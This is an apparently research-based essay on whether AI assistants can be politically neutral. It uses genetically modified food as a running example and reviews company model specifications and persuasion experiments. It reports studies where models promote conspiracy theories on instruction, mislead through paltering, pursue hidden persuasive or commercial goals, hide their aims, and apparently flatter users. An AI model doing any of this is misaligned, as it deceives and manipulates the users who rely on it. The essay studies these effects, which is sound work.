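Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no assistant can be fully neutral. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to neutrality promotes values such as tolerance and civility. Neutrality is also technically difficult because training data and the people who rate answers are biased, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

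They still think developers should get closer to neutrality where they can, and use the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight methods, which the table applies to the question about GM food.

| Method | What it could mean for GM food | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It mentions only that GM foods have been on sale since 1994 | The user may be confused or frustrated |
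| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | The answer is long and may make weak views look strong |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The label doesn't remove the slant |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone much the same answer, whatever it knows about them | Users have less control |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their outlook | Views don't get impartial treatment |
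| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's general leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leanings | The overall picture is harder to interpret |

These methods can lead to different answers. Uniform neutrality gives a worried shopper and a plant scientist the same account of GM food, while reflective neutrality might tell the shopper that their fears are justified, so a developer who promises only a "neutral" assistant hasn't told users which kind they will get.

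Stray's proposal, a form of pluralism, gives developers a way to choose among answers that include several views, but no way to decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues take the idea of reasonable pluralism from the philosopher John Rawls, and they note that he left the word "reasonable" vague on purpose. They also warn that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who draws equally on all of them may have to include worse information.

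### How equal space misleads readers

Journalists have long argued about false balance. PBS's *Avoiding false equivalence* gives the example of a report on volunteers cleaning up a coastline after a storm. If the reporter mentions climate change, fairness doesn't require equal coverage for people who deny it. Readers may want equal coverage anyway. In a 2022 Pew poll that the magazine CJR describes, 76% of American adults but only 44% of journalists agreed that journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage. If users expect something similar of assistants, a developer who relied on their ratings might end up with answer A.

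Giving opposing claims equal space can change what readers think experts believe. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read a news article with claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, an article with only one side, or an unrelated article. Readers of the balanced article were more likely to think that experts were divided, which helped to explain why they were also less certain that vaccines don't cause autism.

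In experiments by Derek Koehler (2016), all participants saw how many members of an expert panel took each side of an issue. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts and were worse at distinguishing issues with a strong consensus from issues without one.

Koehler's result suggests that adding the 88% survey figure to answer A might not fix it, because the matching paragraphs would still imply an even split. Answer B may do better because it explains what the critics want and how that relates to the main claim, but this is only a reasonable guess, since neither experiment tested an answer like B. Ethics and Journalism's *Collier Award Issue Spotlight* warns reporters about the similar mistake of chasing a lively quotation from one side while making clear that it has no factual basis.

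Equal time is sometimes appropriate. News Literacy Matters recommends it for opposing lawyers in a Supreme Court case, for candidates in a debate and for breaking stories whose facts are still in dispute. A reader who sees two lawyers quoted at equal length knows that each represents a client, and is unlikely to conclude that legal scholars are evenly split.

Supporters of even-handedness can therefore reject A. If an assistant judges both sides of the GM debate by the same standard of evidence, the claim that foods on sale are dangerous will come out much weaker than its opposite, and a fair answer will reflect that. But some accounts of neutrality seem to favour A. Sanger, one of Wikipedia's founders, wants readers to be unable to tell which side of a dispute the author is on, and he says that the number of words, among other things, should not favour either side. Answer B would probably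 fail this test.

### When one side rejects a well-supported fact

Maximum equal approval has the same difficulty. Suppose there are only two draft answers, A and B. Among people who think GM food is safe, 60% say A represents them fairly and 80% say B does. Among those who think it is dangerous, 60% say A does and 40% say B does. Under the rule, A wins. People who refuse to accept a fact can therefore lower the ranking of any answer that states it plainly.

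Stray replies that he and his colleagues designed the rule for questions of value, not purely factual ones. He also thinks an assistant can give the consensus answer when there is no real debate about a question. But the public does debate the safety of GM food, so the rule may still apply to it. In any case, Stray and his colleagues doubt that facts and values separate neatly, since many factual disputes are really about which sources to trust.

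Stray and colleagues also expect people to rate misleading answers poorly. If an answer made a bad argument against GM food, people who thought GM food was safe would disapprove, and the answer would score worse. They accept that this prediction is untested. It seems plausible for false statements and crude arguments, but less so for A, because every sentence in it is true and it includes the view that GM food is safe. To object, people who hold that view would have to notice that A leaves out how many scientists agree with them. Since readers tend to underestimate that agreement, many would probably not notice the omission.

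Stray uses the shape of the Earth as a test case. He thinks it would be tiresome for an assistant to qualify every mention of a round Earth, because there is endless nonsense to refute. But if the user believes the Earth is flat, he would include the best arguments for that view, because leaving them out would be disrespectful and the arguments for a round Earth should win anyway. If an important policy depended on the question, he thinks perhaps everyone should see both sides, so that the false view can "fail on the merits".

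This makes the answer depend on who is asking and what is at stake, as well as on the evidence. It also means that a false belief gets more attention as it spreads, which Stray and colleagues openly accept. Under the rule they suggest, an answer with room for *k* positions must represent any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With three positions, the threshold is one third. The 38% of Americans who called GM foods unsafe in Pew's later survey would pass it if they were like-minded enough, however weak their evidence. Stray and colleagues fear that a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. Stray also worries that someone could make a model treat a fringe view as popular, for example by planting text in its training data.

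A developer could keep the useful part of the rule by first rejecting any draft that misstates or obscures the evidence, such as A, and then choosing among the rest by maximum equal approval. If adding a sentence to B about why people worry about seed companies raised approval among critics from 40% to 55%, and lowered it among supporters only from 80% to 75%, the rule would favour the longer version. Critics would feel better represented, and the answer would not have to present scientists as evenly split. But the developer would still need a way to decide which claims are well enough supported to be exempt from the approval test.

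### When is a question settled?

Philosophers of education have debated a similar problem. A teacher can present a question as settled and try to get pupils to accept the answer, or present it as open and describe the competing views impartially. Michael Hand (2008) asks how the teacher should decide which to do.

One criterion for treating a question as open is whether the public disagrees about it. This is easy to check and spares the teacher from judging who is right. But it would let ignorance or a well-funded campaign reopen any question. If advertisers persuaded a third of the public that smoking was harmless, schools would have to teach its effects on health as an open question. The criterion would also make the safety of GM foods on sale an open question. The proposal to include any large enough group relies on much the same criterion.

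Expert agreement works better for GM food. Experts agree about the health risk of the foods now on sale, but not about whether glyphosate causes cancer. An outsider can also check whether they agree by looking at a survey or a report from a national academy. But the experts may be wrong, as educated people in Wollstonecraft's time were about women. They also can't settle questions of value, such as whether it is wrong to alter a plant's genes.

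Hand prefers Robert Dearden's criterion, which counts a question as open only if people can hold contrary views without being unreasonable. He thinks schools should help pupils think rationally. A teacher who presents a question as open when the evidence or argument is decisive gives pupils a false idea of which view the reasons support. By Dearden's criterion, neither public opinion nor a vote among experts settles a question by itself.

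The criterion can also settle moral questions. Hand has argued that schools should teach that there is nothing morally wrong with homosexuality, because the arguments to the contrary fail. If public disagreement were the test, schools would have had to present the question as open. But someone has to judge which arguments fail, and people whose arguments are excluded may reasonably ask why that person should decide. That is hard for a teacher with one class to answer, and much harder for a company whose users live in countries with very different moral traditions.

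For empirical questions, an assistant could treat expert agreement as strong but not conclusive evidence that contrary views are unreasonable. It would need much stronger grounds to call a question of value settled. It should also apply these standards to specific claims instead of whole topics. For example, it is close to settled that GM foods on sale are no riskier to health than other foods, but not that current tests are strict enough for any new GM product.

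An assistant that begins with "Most scientists think", as in answer B, reports the agreement without claiming that the question is settled. That statement would still be accurate if the scientists turned out to be wrong, so an assistant can say something useful even when it can't tell whether a question is settled.

### What the companies tell their assistants

*Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's description of how it wants its models to behave, begins its rules on contested topics by stating that an assistant must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". OpenAI says steering can include concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial topics. It wants the assistant to help users explore a topic without trying to influence their conclusions.

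For factual questions, OpenAI tells the assistant to emphasise by default the positions with the strongest scientific support. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally give context without taking a stance, although it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Where no valid opposing view exists, it should answer plainly and avoid false neutrality. It may explain that a theory has no factual support, but should not try to persuade the user.

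OpenAI therefore allows emphasis that follows the evidence, but not emphasis that serves an agenda. It also asks for the strongest arguments on each side. C doesn't give these, because it reduces the critics' case to "some calls for more testing".

OpenAI comes closest to drawing the line between settled and contested questions when it tells the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures often agree, but they don't on GM food. When Pew compared scientists with the public, most scientists accepted that the foods are safe and most of the public did not. OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Critics of GM food should get a large part of the answer if it is the public's, but a small part if it is the experts'.

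OpenAI also lets users and outside developers override the default. In one of its examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, perhaps without the user's knowledge. A seed company could presumably likewise build an assistant that answers like C. OpenAI is stricter about its own ChatGPT, where outside customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could keep users from forming an informed opinion.

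Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on the model's judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people across political divides, and asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and be reticent about its own opinions. This reticence isn't meant to cover questions on which the evidence is clear. Anthropic also says that Claude can deceive through selective emphasis or misleading implication, even when each statement is true. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic regards that as a warning sign of manipulation, which is close to the publicity test that C and D failed.

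Applied to the five answers, the two documents lead to similar results.

| Answer | Rules for ChatGPT | Rules for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| A | Probably not allowed, unless "acceptance" means public acceptance | Probably not allowed, because the evidence on foods now on sale is clear |
| B | Allowed | Allowed |
| C | Doubtful, because it omits the critics' best arguments | Doubtful, because its emphasis may mislead |
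| D | Not allowed, because it conceals a relevant dispute | Not allowed, because it creates a false impression |
| E | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Other companies have published less detailed rules. Google's guidance for its Gemini app calls for a range of views when a user asks for an opinion without giving their own, but it is unclear whether "Is GM food safe?" counts as a request for an opinion or a fact. In July 2025, xAI's published instructions directed Grok to consult sources from all parties on current events, to assume that opinions in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Grok could give answer B under those instructions, but consulting sources from all parties could easily lead to answer A as well.

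None of these companies provides a list of settled questions, and no one could write a complete one. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules and admits that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". For example, a user who thinks Claude has wrongly treated a claim about GM food as settled has no written criterion to point to. OpenAI gives its users a criterion, that attention to a view should be proportionate to its acceptance, but they would first have to find out whose acceptance counts.

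## Do users respond to an assistant's emphasis as they would to evidence?

Levy expects readers to treat an assistant's emphasis as a recommendation. People usually give a recommendation less weight once they learn that someone paid for it or picked it at random. If emphasis instead works on readers without engaging their reasoning, learning where it came from should make little difference. Experiments can help decide between these possibilities, but most have varied an AI's arguments rather than its emphasis.

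### What each view predicts

If readers treat the order of points in an answer as evidence, the order should stop affecting them once they learn that it was random, as in Gadsby's proposed test of defaults. Its effect should also shrink if they learn that the writer stood to gain, and grow if they learn that the assistant has usually been right about such questions. If order bypasses reasoning, learning these things should make little difference. Both may be partly true, so the useful measure is how much of the effect remains after a warning.

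A warning should lead readers to discount an answer's emphasis more than its facts. Someone who learns that a seed company wrote answer C has good reason to ignore the order of its sentences, but much less reason to ignore the National Academies' review. They should still be a little more cautious about the facts, because the company could have left out unfavourable ones. So if a warning changes nothing, readers may have judged the facts on their merits, or they may have failed to consider how the writer selected them.

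Defenders of paternalism need emphasis to make people's beliefs more accurate, including beliefs about related questions, but they don't need it to work as evidence. People who define manipulation as hidden influence predict that readers won't notice they are being influenced. Supporters of even-handedness would hope that a conversation with an assistant changes people's views much as a balanced public discussion does.

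### Facts and conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to an AI could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and explained why. A language model condensed this into a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one analysis and 1.15 in another, and the effect lasted at least two months.

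To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment included 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The model's instructions were to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The model gave replies about half as long | 13.8 |
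| Participants were told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants were told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model's instructions were to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the standard one. In it, the model still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks.

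A second experiment, with 903 participants, showed that the effect doesn't depend on a long exchange. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's reasons, and 1.4 after a conversation about something unrelated.

These results make it hard to argue that AI changes minds mainly through charm or persistence. They support Levy's general view that people respond to reasons, even people with a reputation for ignoring them. But the version without evidence removed several things at once, including specific facts, named sources and precise claims, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. It also provides little evidence about emphasis, because participants were responding to arguments that bore directly on their beliefs.

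There is less evidence on how users respond to a source's record of being right. When Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a fall in belief that was about 2 points larger. Belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. In another experiment they describe, participants who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as those who knew it was an AI. None of these experiments varied what participants were told about how often a particular assistant had been right, which is different from their general trust in AI.

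### How the number of claims affects persuasion

Several studies suggest that an AI persuades partly by giving people a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned models different instructions for discussing political issues, so they could compare the average number of claims each set of instructions produced with participants' attitudes afterwards. The research involved nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models, according to Maynard (2026) in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*. Telling a model to use many facts was the most effective strategy, and tailoring messages to individuals made only a small difference.

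*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI became about as persuasive as human experts when researchers limited how much it could say. The number of checkable claims accounted for much of the AI's advantage and helped explain why some of the humans were more persuasive than others.

Readers who are persuaded by the number of supporting claims may be reasoning sensibly. If people had to search for each fact, someone who could list twenty would probably have a stronger case than someone who could list three. But a language model can easily produce twenty. Maynard argues that fluent, helpful replies mislead people for a similar reason. A person usually needs knowledge or effort to be fluent and helpful, but a model can be both whether or not it has good grounds for what it says. He calls these features "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't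 indicate what they would in a human speaker. This is a hypothesis about how people judge AI, not an experimental result.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured information by counting claims, accurate or not, and estimated accuracy separately. Answer C lists several points in favour of GM food and one vague point against. Readers who go by the number of claims would find C more persuasive than B, even though C's extra points add little to the case. But halving the length of the replies about conspiracies did not weaken their effect, so the number of claims can't be all that matters.

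### Arguing for false conclusions

If people responded only to good evidence, it would be much harder for an AI to persuade them of something false than of something true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. Automated fact-checks rated about 91% of these theories false.

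In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. Participants in the first experiment also rated the two chatbots as about equally biased.

The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for one now raised it by only 4.6. The increase was smaller partly because the model sometimes didn't argue for the theory at all, and in some of those conversations it argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% of the standard model's effect without the instruction.

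It did this partly by *paltering*, or using true statements to give a false impression. For example, a model could emphasise a suspicious detail and leave out the innocent explanation. In all three experiments, participants moved toward the conspiracy even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. This result is the closest these experiments come to answer C, and it shows that checking each sentence is not enough to tell whether an answer misleads. It is not a pure test of selection, because instructing the model to be truthful reduced false claims but did not eliminate them.

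The participants may have reasoned well. Someone who hears fabricated evidence that a plot occurred, and can't check it during the conversation, may be right to become more confident that it did. But the experiments show that a developer can't conclude from how much an answer changed users' minds that it gave them good evidence.

The results showed some sign of an advantage for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a conspiracy theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. In the fourth, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against conspiracies changed what participants were willing to share much more than arguments for conspiracies did, even though both moved private beliefs by similar amounts when models followed their instructions.

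The fourth experiment also compared newer models. When told to argue for a conspiracy, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually did, and raised users' belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the conspiracy, and its users' belief fell by 14 points. So developers can make a model resist some misleading instructions, but most had not done so for instructions to promote a conspiracy.

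### Hidden goals and slanted text

A user who asks about GM food doesn't usually expect the assistant to argue for a view. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, where they gave a model a goal that participants didn't know about. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investment and health. In the investment task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and the model's goal was to push them toward one of the two.

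One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and guilt. A second group talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. A third group read cards that also favoured one side. The researchers measured whether people's opinions grew stronger or switched sides, and whether people would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

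On public policy, 30.3% of the replies from models told to manipulate contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% from models given only a goal. Yet people who talked to the first kind of model did not change their opinions significantly more often than people who talked to the second, and on most measures both groups changed their opinions more often than people who read the cards. On investment, both kinds of conversation again had more effect than the cards, and the instruction to manipulate increased the effect on only one measure. On health, a model given only a goal strengthened existing opinions less often than the cards did, perhaps because it stuck closely to its instructions and participants found it repetitive.

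A hidden goal was therefore often enough to influence people, and adding crude manipulation often had no further effect. Replies that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction, perhaps because the model used them more on people who were already resisting. It is unclear how the milder conversations worked. They may have given people better explanations than the cards did, or selected facts more cleverly, and there was no neutral conversation to compare them with.

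People can also pick up a model's views when nobody has told it to persuade them. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned voters to discuss political issues with a chatbot in a setting meant to inform them. These voters became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference. The effect was no smaller among people who knew more about language models or followed the news more closely. If familiarity with AI taught people how far to trust a chatbot, we might expect it to matter, but it doesn't tell them which way a particular model leans.

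Writing tools can have a similar influence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes a shift in people's opinions about social media after they wrote with a slanted assistant that suggested how to continue their text. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with a biased system become more biased themselves. Users in both cases can adopt a view without reading an argument for it, so the influence is harder to explain as a response to evidence. But suggestions and repeated judgments can still give people information about what someone else thinks, so these findings don't prove that the influence bypasses people's reasoning.

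### Warnings, labels and corrections

The clearest prediction of the evidence view is that if people rely on an assistant's apparent neutrality, disclosing that it has an aim should make them more cautious.

Telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds had little visible effect in the conspiracy experiment. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning and 10.9 without it. But the experiment was too small to show whether the warning mattered. After adjusting for starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues could not rule out that it had reduced the fall in belief by about 6 points, more than half, or increased it slightly. And because the model gave people arguments they could assess, even careful reasoners might not have changed their beliefs much less when warned.

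*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides a harder test, because the recommendations had nothing to do with quality. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep. A computer had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to take a sponsored book, 61.2% did. When the researchers also warned people and labeled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% did, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

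Participants were also bad at identifying which books the model was promoting. Their average score was 17.9% after the unlabelled sales pitch, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero, and only 35.1% with warnings and labels. When the researchers told the model to hide its aim, the score fell to 9.5%, though the model also became less effective, with 40.7% of participants choosing a sponsored book. This fits the account of manipulation as hidden influence, but it also shows that influence can be strong when it is fairly easy to see.

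Later in the experiment, people could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and about a third kept it. They could decide again after learning which books the chatbot had promoted. In the groups that had heard a sales pitch, the share who kept the book then dropped by about 5 percentage points, a real but modest response to the information. Some people may have liked their book by then, so keeping it doesn't prove that they ignored the disclosure.

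Knowing about a distortion doesn't always make people reject it. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Readers thought the AI-assisted writers were more opinionated and more competent. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI's text after the researchers pointed them out. They may have thought the better prose was worth the distortion. In another test with 8,798 readers, the more the AI distorted a text, the more persuasive readers found it.

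Detailed corrections worked much better than labels. After the experiments in which an AI promoted conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level.

| What people learned | When | What happened |
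|---|---|---|
| The AI would try to change their minds | Before the conversation | No clear reduction, though a large one remains possible |
| Some books were sponsored | Before and during the choice | No clear reduction |
| Which books the chatbot had promoted | After the choice | A small drop in the share who kept their book |
| How the AI had distorted their writing | Before choosing a text | They still preferred the AI's version |
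| Which claims were false, and why | After the conversation | Belief fell below its starting level |

The last row combines a disclosure with new evidence, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The pattern suggests that people use specific information about what is wrong with an answer, but respond little to a general notice that someone is trying to influence them. That would be reasonable if the notice says only that an answer "may be biased", because the user then has to guess the direction and size of the bias.

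This is a reason for assistants not to rely on a standard disclaimer. Readers of answer B learn which foods the consensus covers and what the dissenting scientists want, which is closer to the kind of information that changed people's minds. Labelling answer C "this answer emphasises the majority view" would probably have less effect. However, none of these experiments compared the two approaches on a scientific question.

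### Order, position and tone

Only a few experiments have varied the features in dispute. In one part of the book experiment, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally. People chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. With an ordinary search page that showed sponsored books near the top, they did so 22.4% of the time, which was not significantly different from either figure. Being first had some effect in the chatbot, but a much smaller one than active persuasion. Salvi and colleagues didn't test whether a label would stop people favouring books that were only placed first.

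Choosing a book also differs from forming a belief. Someone may take the first book that looks good enough, as Parmer's shoppers did with snacks, without thinking it's the best one.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, measured attitudes instead. They showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on public controversies, some of which included an AI summary that leaned toward one side. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but placement made no difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Levy would say that readers took the higher placement as a sign of importance. A simpler explanation is that more people read what is at the top. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know who had read the summary and what those readers thought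 its placement meant.

Unlike the other answers, answer D steers users through *stated certainty* when it calls the question settled. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied stated certainty together with the amount of detail in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Their 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading a short AI reply. A low-confidence reply could say that the host of the 2016 Olympics "might be" Rio de Janeiro, while a high-confidence one used words like "clearly" or "proven".

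Detailed replies with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident replies also moved people, but were less likely to make them switch sides. Participants were more likely to move against a reply that sounded unsure, often because they had misread which side it took. This looks more like judgment than a tendency to believe whatever sounds certain, but people may dislike an overconfident tone for many reasons, and participants had no information about how often the AI's confidence was justified. The results also suggest that D's last sentence might be less effective than its writer hopes, at least for readers who already think GM food is dangerous.

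### The deliberative-poll standard

Cosmos Institute proposed judging an assistant by whether it changes people's views as a deliberative poll would. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) made this comparison in *DeliberationBench*. Participants in deliberative polls read balanced briefing materials, discuss an issue in small groups and question competing experts. People who disagree about the right policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

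One study used 65 policy proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as voting reform, energy, taxes and the design of chatbots. It assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models. Three quarters discussed one of the topics in the polls, and the rest discussed travel. Of those who discussed a poll topic, about 44% said the conversation had changed their views on at least some of the proposals.

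Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction in the conversations with AI as it had in the polls. There was no such relationship among the people who talked about travel, so it didn't come merely from using a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some of them much more than others.

Unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Opinions across all participants converged in the polls but became slightly more spread out after people talked to an AI, though the increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been telling people what they wanted to hear. The average change in support can hide this. If a model raised support by two points among a proposal's supporters and lowered it by one point among its opponents, average support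 in an evenly split group would rise by half a point, but the two sides would be three points further apart.

Using the polls as a standard has other problems. The comparison mostly measures direction, so a model that moved people three times as far as the polls did could still correlate perfectly with them. The standard could let a deceptive assistant pass, and it could count against one that gave people an excellent argument the poll had missed. The researchers acknowledge that matching the polls doesn't show how a model changed people's minds, and they don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They also point out that the polls can go out of date and that all their participants were American.

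The standard would also be difficult to apply to GM food, because the organisers would have to write the briefing materials and choose the experts. If they gave supporters and critics equal time, participants might conclude that scientists were evenly split, as readers of answer A might. If they gave time in proportion to expert opinion, they would already have decided how much emphasis the consensus deserves. A deliberative poll is therefore a better guide on questions like taxes, where values matter and experts can't settle the answer, than on the health risks of foods now on sale.

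### An experiment with answers B and C

None of these studies keeps the facts in an answer fixed, changes how it arranges them, and then tells some readers why it has that arrangement. Answers B and C could be the starting point for one that does, but they would need some editing because they contain different facts. Here are two versions that contain the same ones:

- **Version B.** "Most scientists think that the GM foods now on sale are as safe as other foods. Some scientists want stricter tests for new GM products. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated difference in health risk, and in 2015 a survey found that 88% of AAAS scientists called GM food safe."
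- **Version C.** "In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated difference in health risk. In 2015 a survey found that 88% of AAAS scientists called GM food safe. Most scientists think that the GM foods now on sale are as safe as other foods, although some scientists want stricter tests for new GM products."

The call for stricter tests is the second sentence of version B and a trailing clause in version C. Researchers would randomly assign people to one version and ask how safe they think the foods on sale are, whether tests for new products are strict enough, and how many scientists agree on each point. If arrangement matters, readers of version C should be less worried about the tests than readers of version B.

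The researchers would also vary what they tell people about the arrangement. One group would get no explanation. Another would read that a computer had chosen the arrangement at random, which would be true. A third would read that a company that sells GM seeds had chosen it. The last group would read that in 90 of 100 earlier answers, this assistant had given the most space to the points that independent experts thought most important. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell participants about any notices they had invented.

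| What readers learn | If arrangement works as evidence | If it bypasses reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Readers of C worry less about tests | Readers of C worry less about tests |
| The arrangement was random | The difference disappears | The difference remains |
| A seed company chose it | The difference shrinks or reverses | The difference remains |
| The assistant has a good record | The difference grows | The difference stays the same |

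Some readers would stop before the end of the answer, and they would miss the dispute more often in version C. That could produce a difference even among people who knew the arrangement was random, and it would have nothing to do with how they reason. So half of the participants should see each sentence on a separate screen and have to click through them all. If the difference persisted among those in this half who knew the arrangement was random, it would be hard to explain as a response to evidence.

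The experiment would have to be large. A plain statement of the scientific consensus moves belief by about 0.12 standard deviations on average, and rearranging an answer probably does less. If rearranging it moved belief by 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,570 readers of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To have the same chance of detecting that a notice removes the effect completely, they would need about 12,600 people across four groups, because they would be comparing one small difference with another. Asking about people's beliefs beforehand could reduce this to about 4,500 if the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8. Detecting a notice that only halves the effect would take four times as many people.

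This design can't test answer D, which omits the dispute. But researchers could give people D, tell half of them that it leaves out a relevant disagreement among scientists, and let everyone ask a follow-up question. If those who were told asked about the disagreement and the others rarely did, that would support the claim that D's influence depends on readers not knowing what is missing.

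## Are assistants reliable enough to mark a question as settled?

Suppose a user thinks a disputed claim is as likely to be true as false, and an assistant calls it settled. How much this should raise the user's confidence depends on how often the assistant calls true claims settled and how often it calls false claims settled.

Suppose an assistant assesses 200 disputed claims, half of them true. If it calls 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones settled, 90 of the 95 claims it calls settled will be true, so a user should be about 95% confident in any one of them. If it instead calls 40% of the false claims settled, only 90 of 130 will be true, and the user should be about 69% confident.

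The user can't tell from the wording which kind of assistant they have. A few checks may not help either, because someone who looked up three claims that the worse assistant called settled would find all three true about a third of the time. Reliability can also vary by subject, so an assistant may rarely call a false claim settled in school chemistry but often do so with last week's news.

Readers of answer D, which calls the safety of GM food settled, depend heavily on these figures, more so than readers of answer B, who can check what most scientists think in a survey.

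### Five people and one source

People rarely rely on a single source, and agreement among several can be much stronger evidence than any one of them. Suppose five friends each look into a claim separately, and each is three times as likely to endorse a truth as a falsehood. A user who starts at even odds should multiply them by three for each friend who endorses the claim. If all five do, the odds are 243 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. But if all five asked the same assistant and repeated its answer, the user has only one piece of evidence. If the assistant is as reliable as one friend, the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Levy would add that friends check what they hear before passing it on, so the probability may be somewhat higher.

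Asking five different assistants is better than asking one assistant five times, but different assistants learn from much of the same text and search many of the same websites. Suppose each endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If their mistakes are independent, agreement among all five again justifies more than 99% confidence that a claim is true. If instead one false claim in ten is so widespread that all five endorse it, while each assistant still endorses 30% of false claims overall, their agreement justifies only about 85% confidence.

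### How often assistants get facts wrong

Published audits mostly count factual errors rather than how often an assistant calls a false claim settled. Their results also differ widely.

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI products. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 5.1% of the answers collected in October contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either an error or a misleading claim. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. On voting procedures, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, and ChatGPT about one time in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had partly used a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that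 it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

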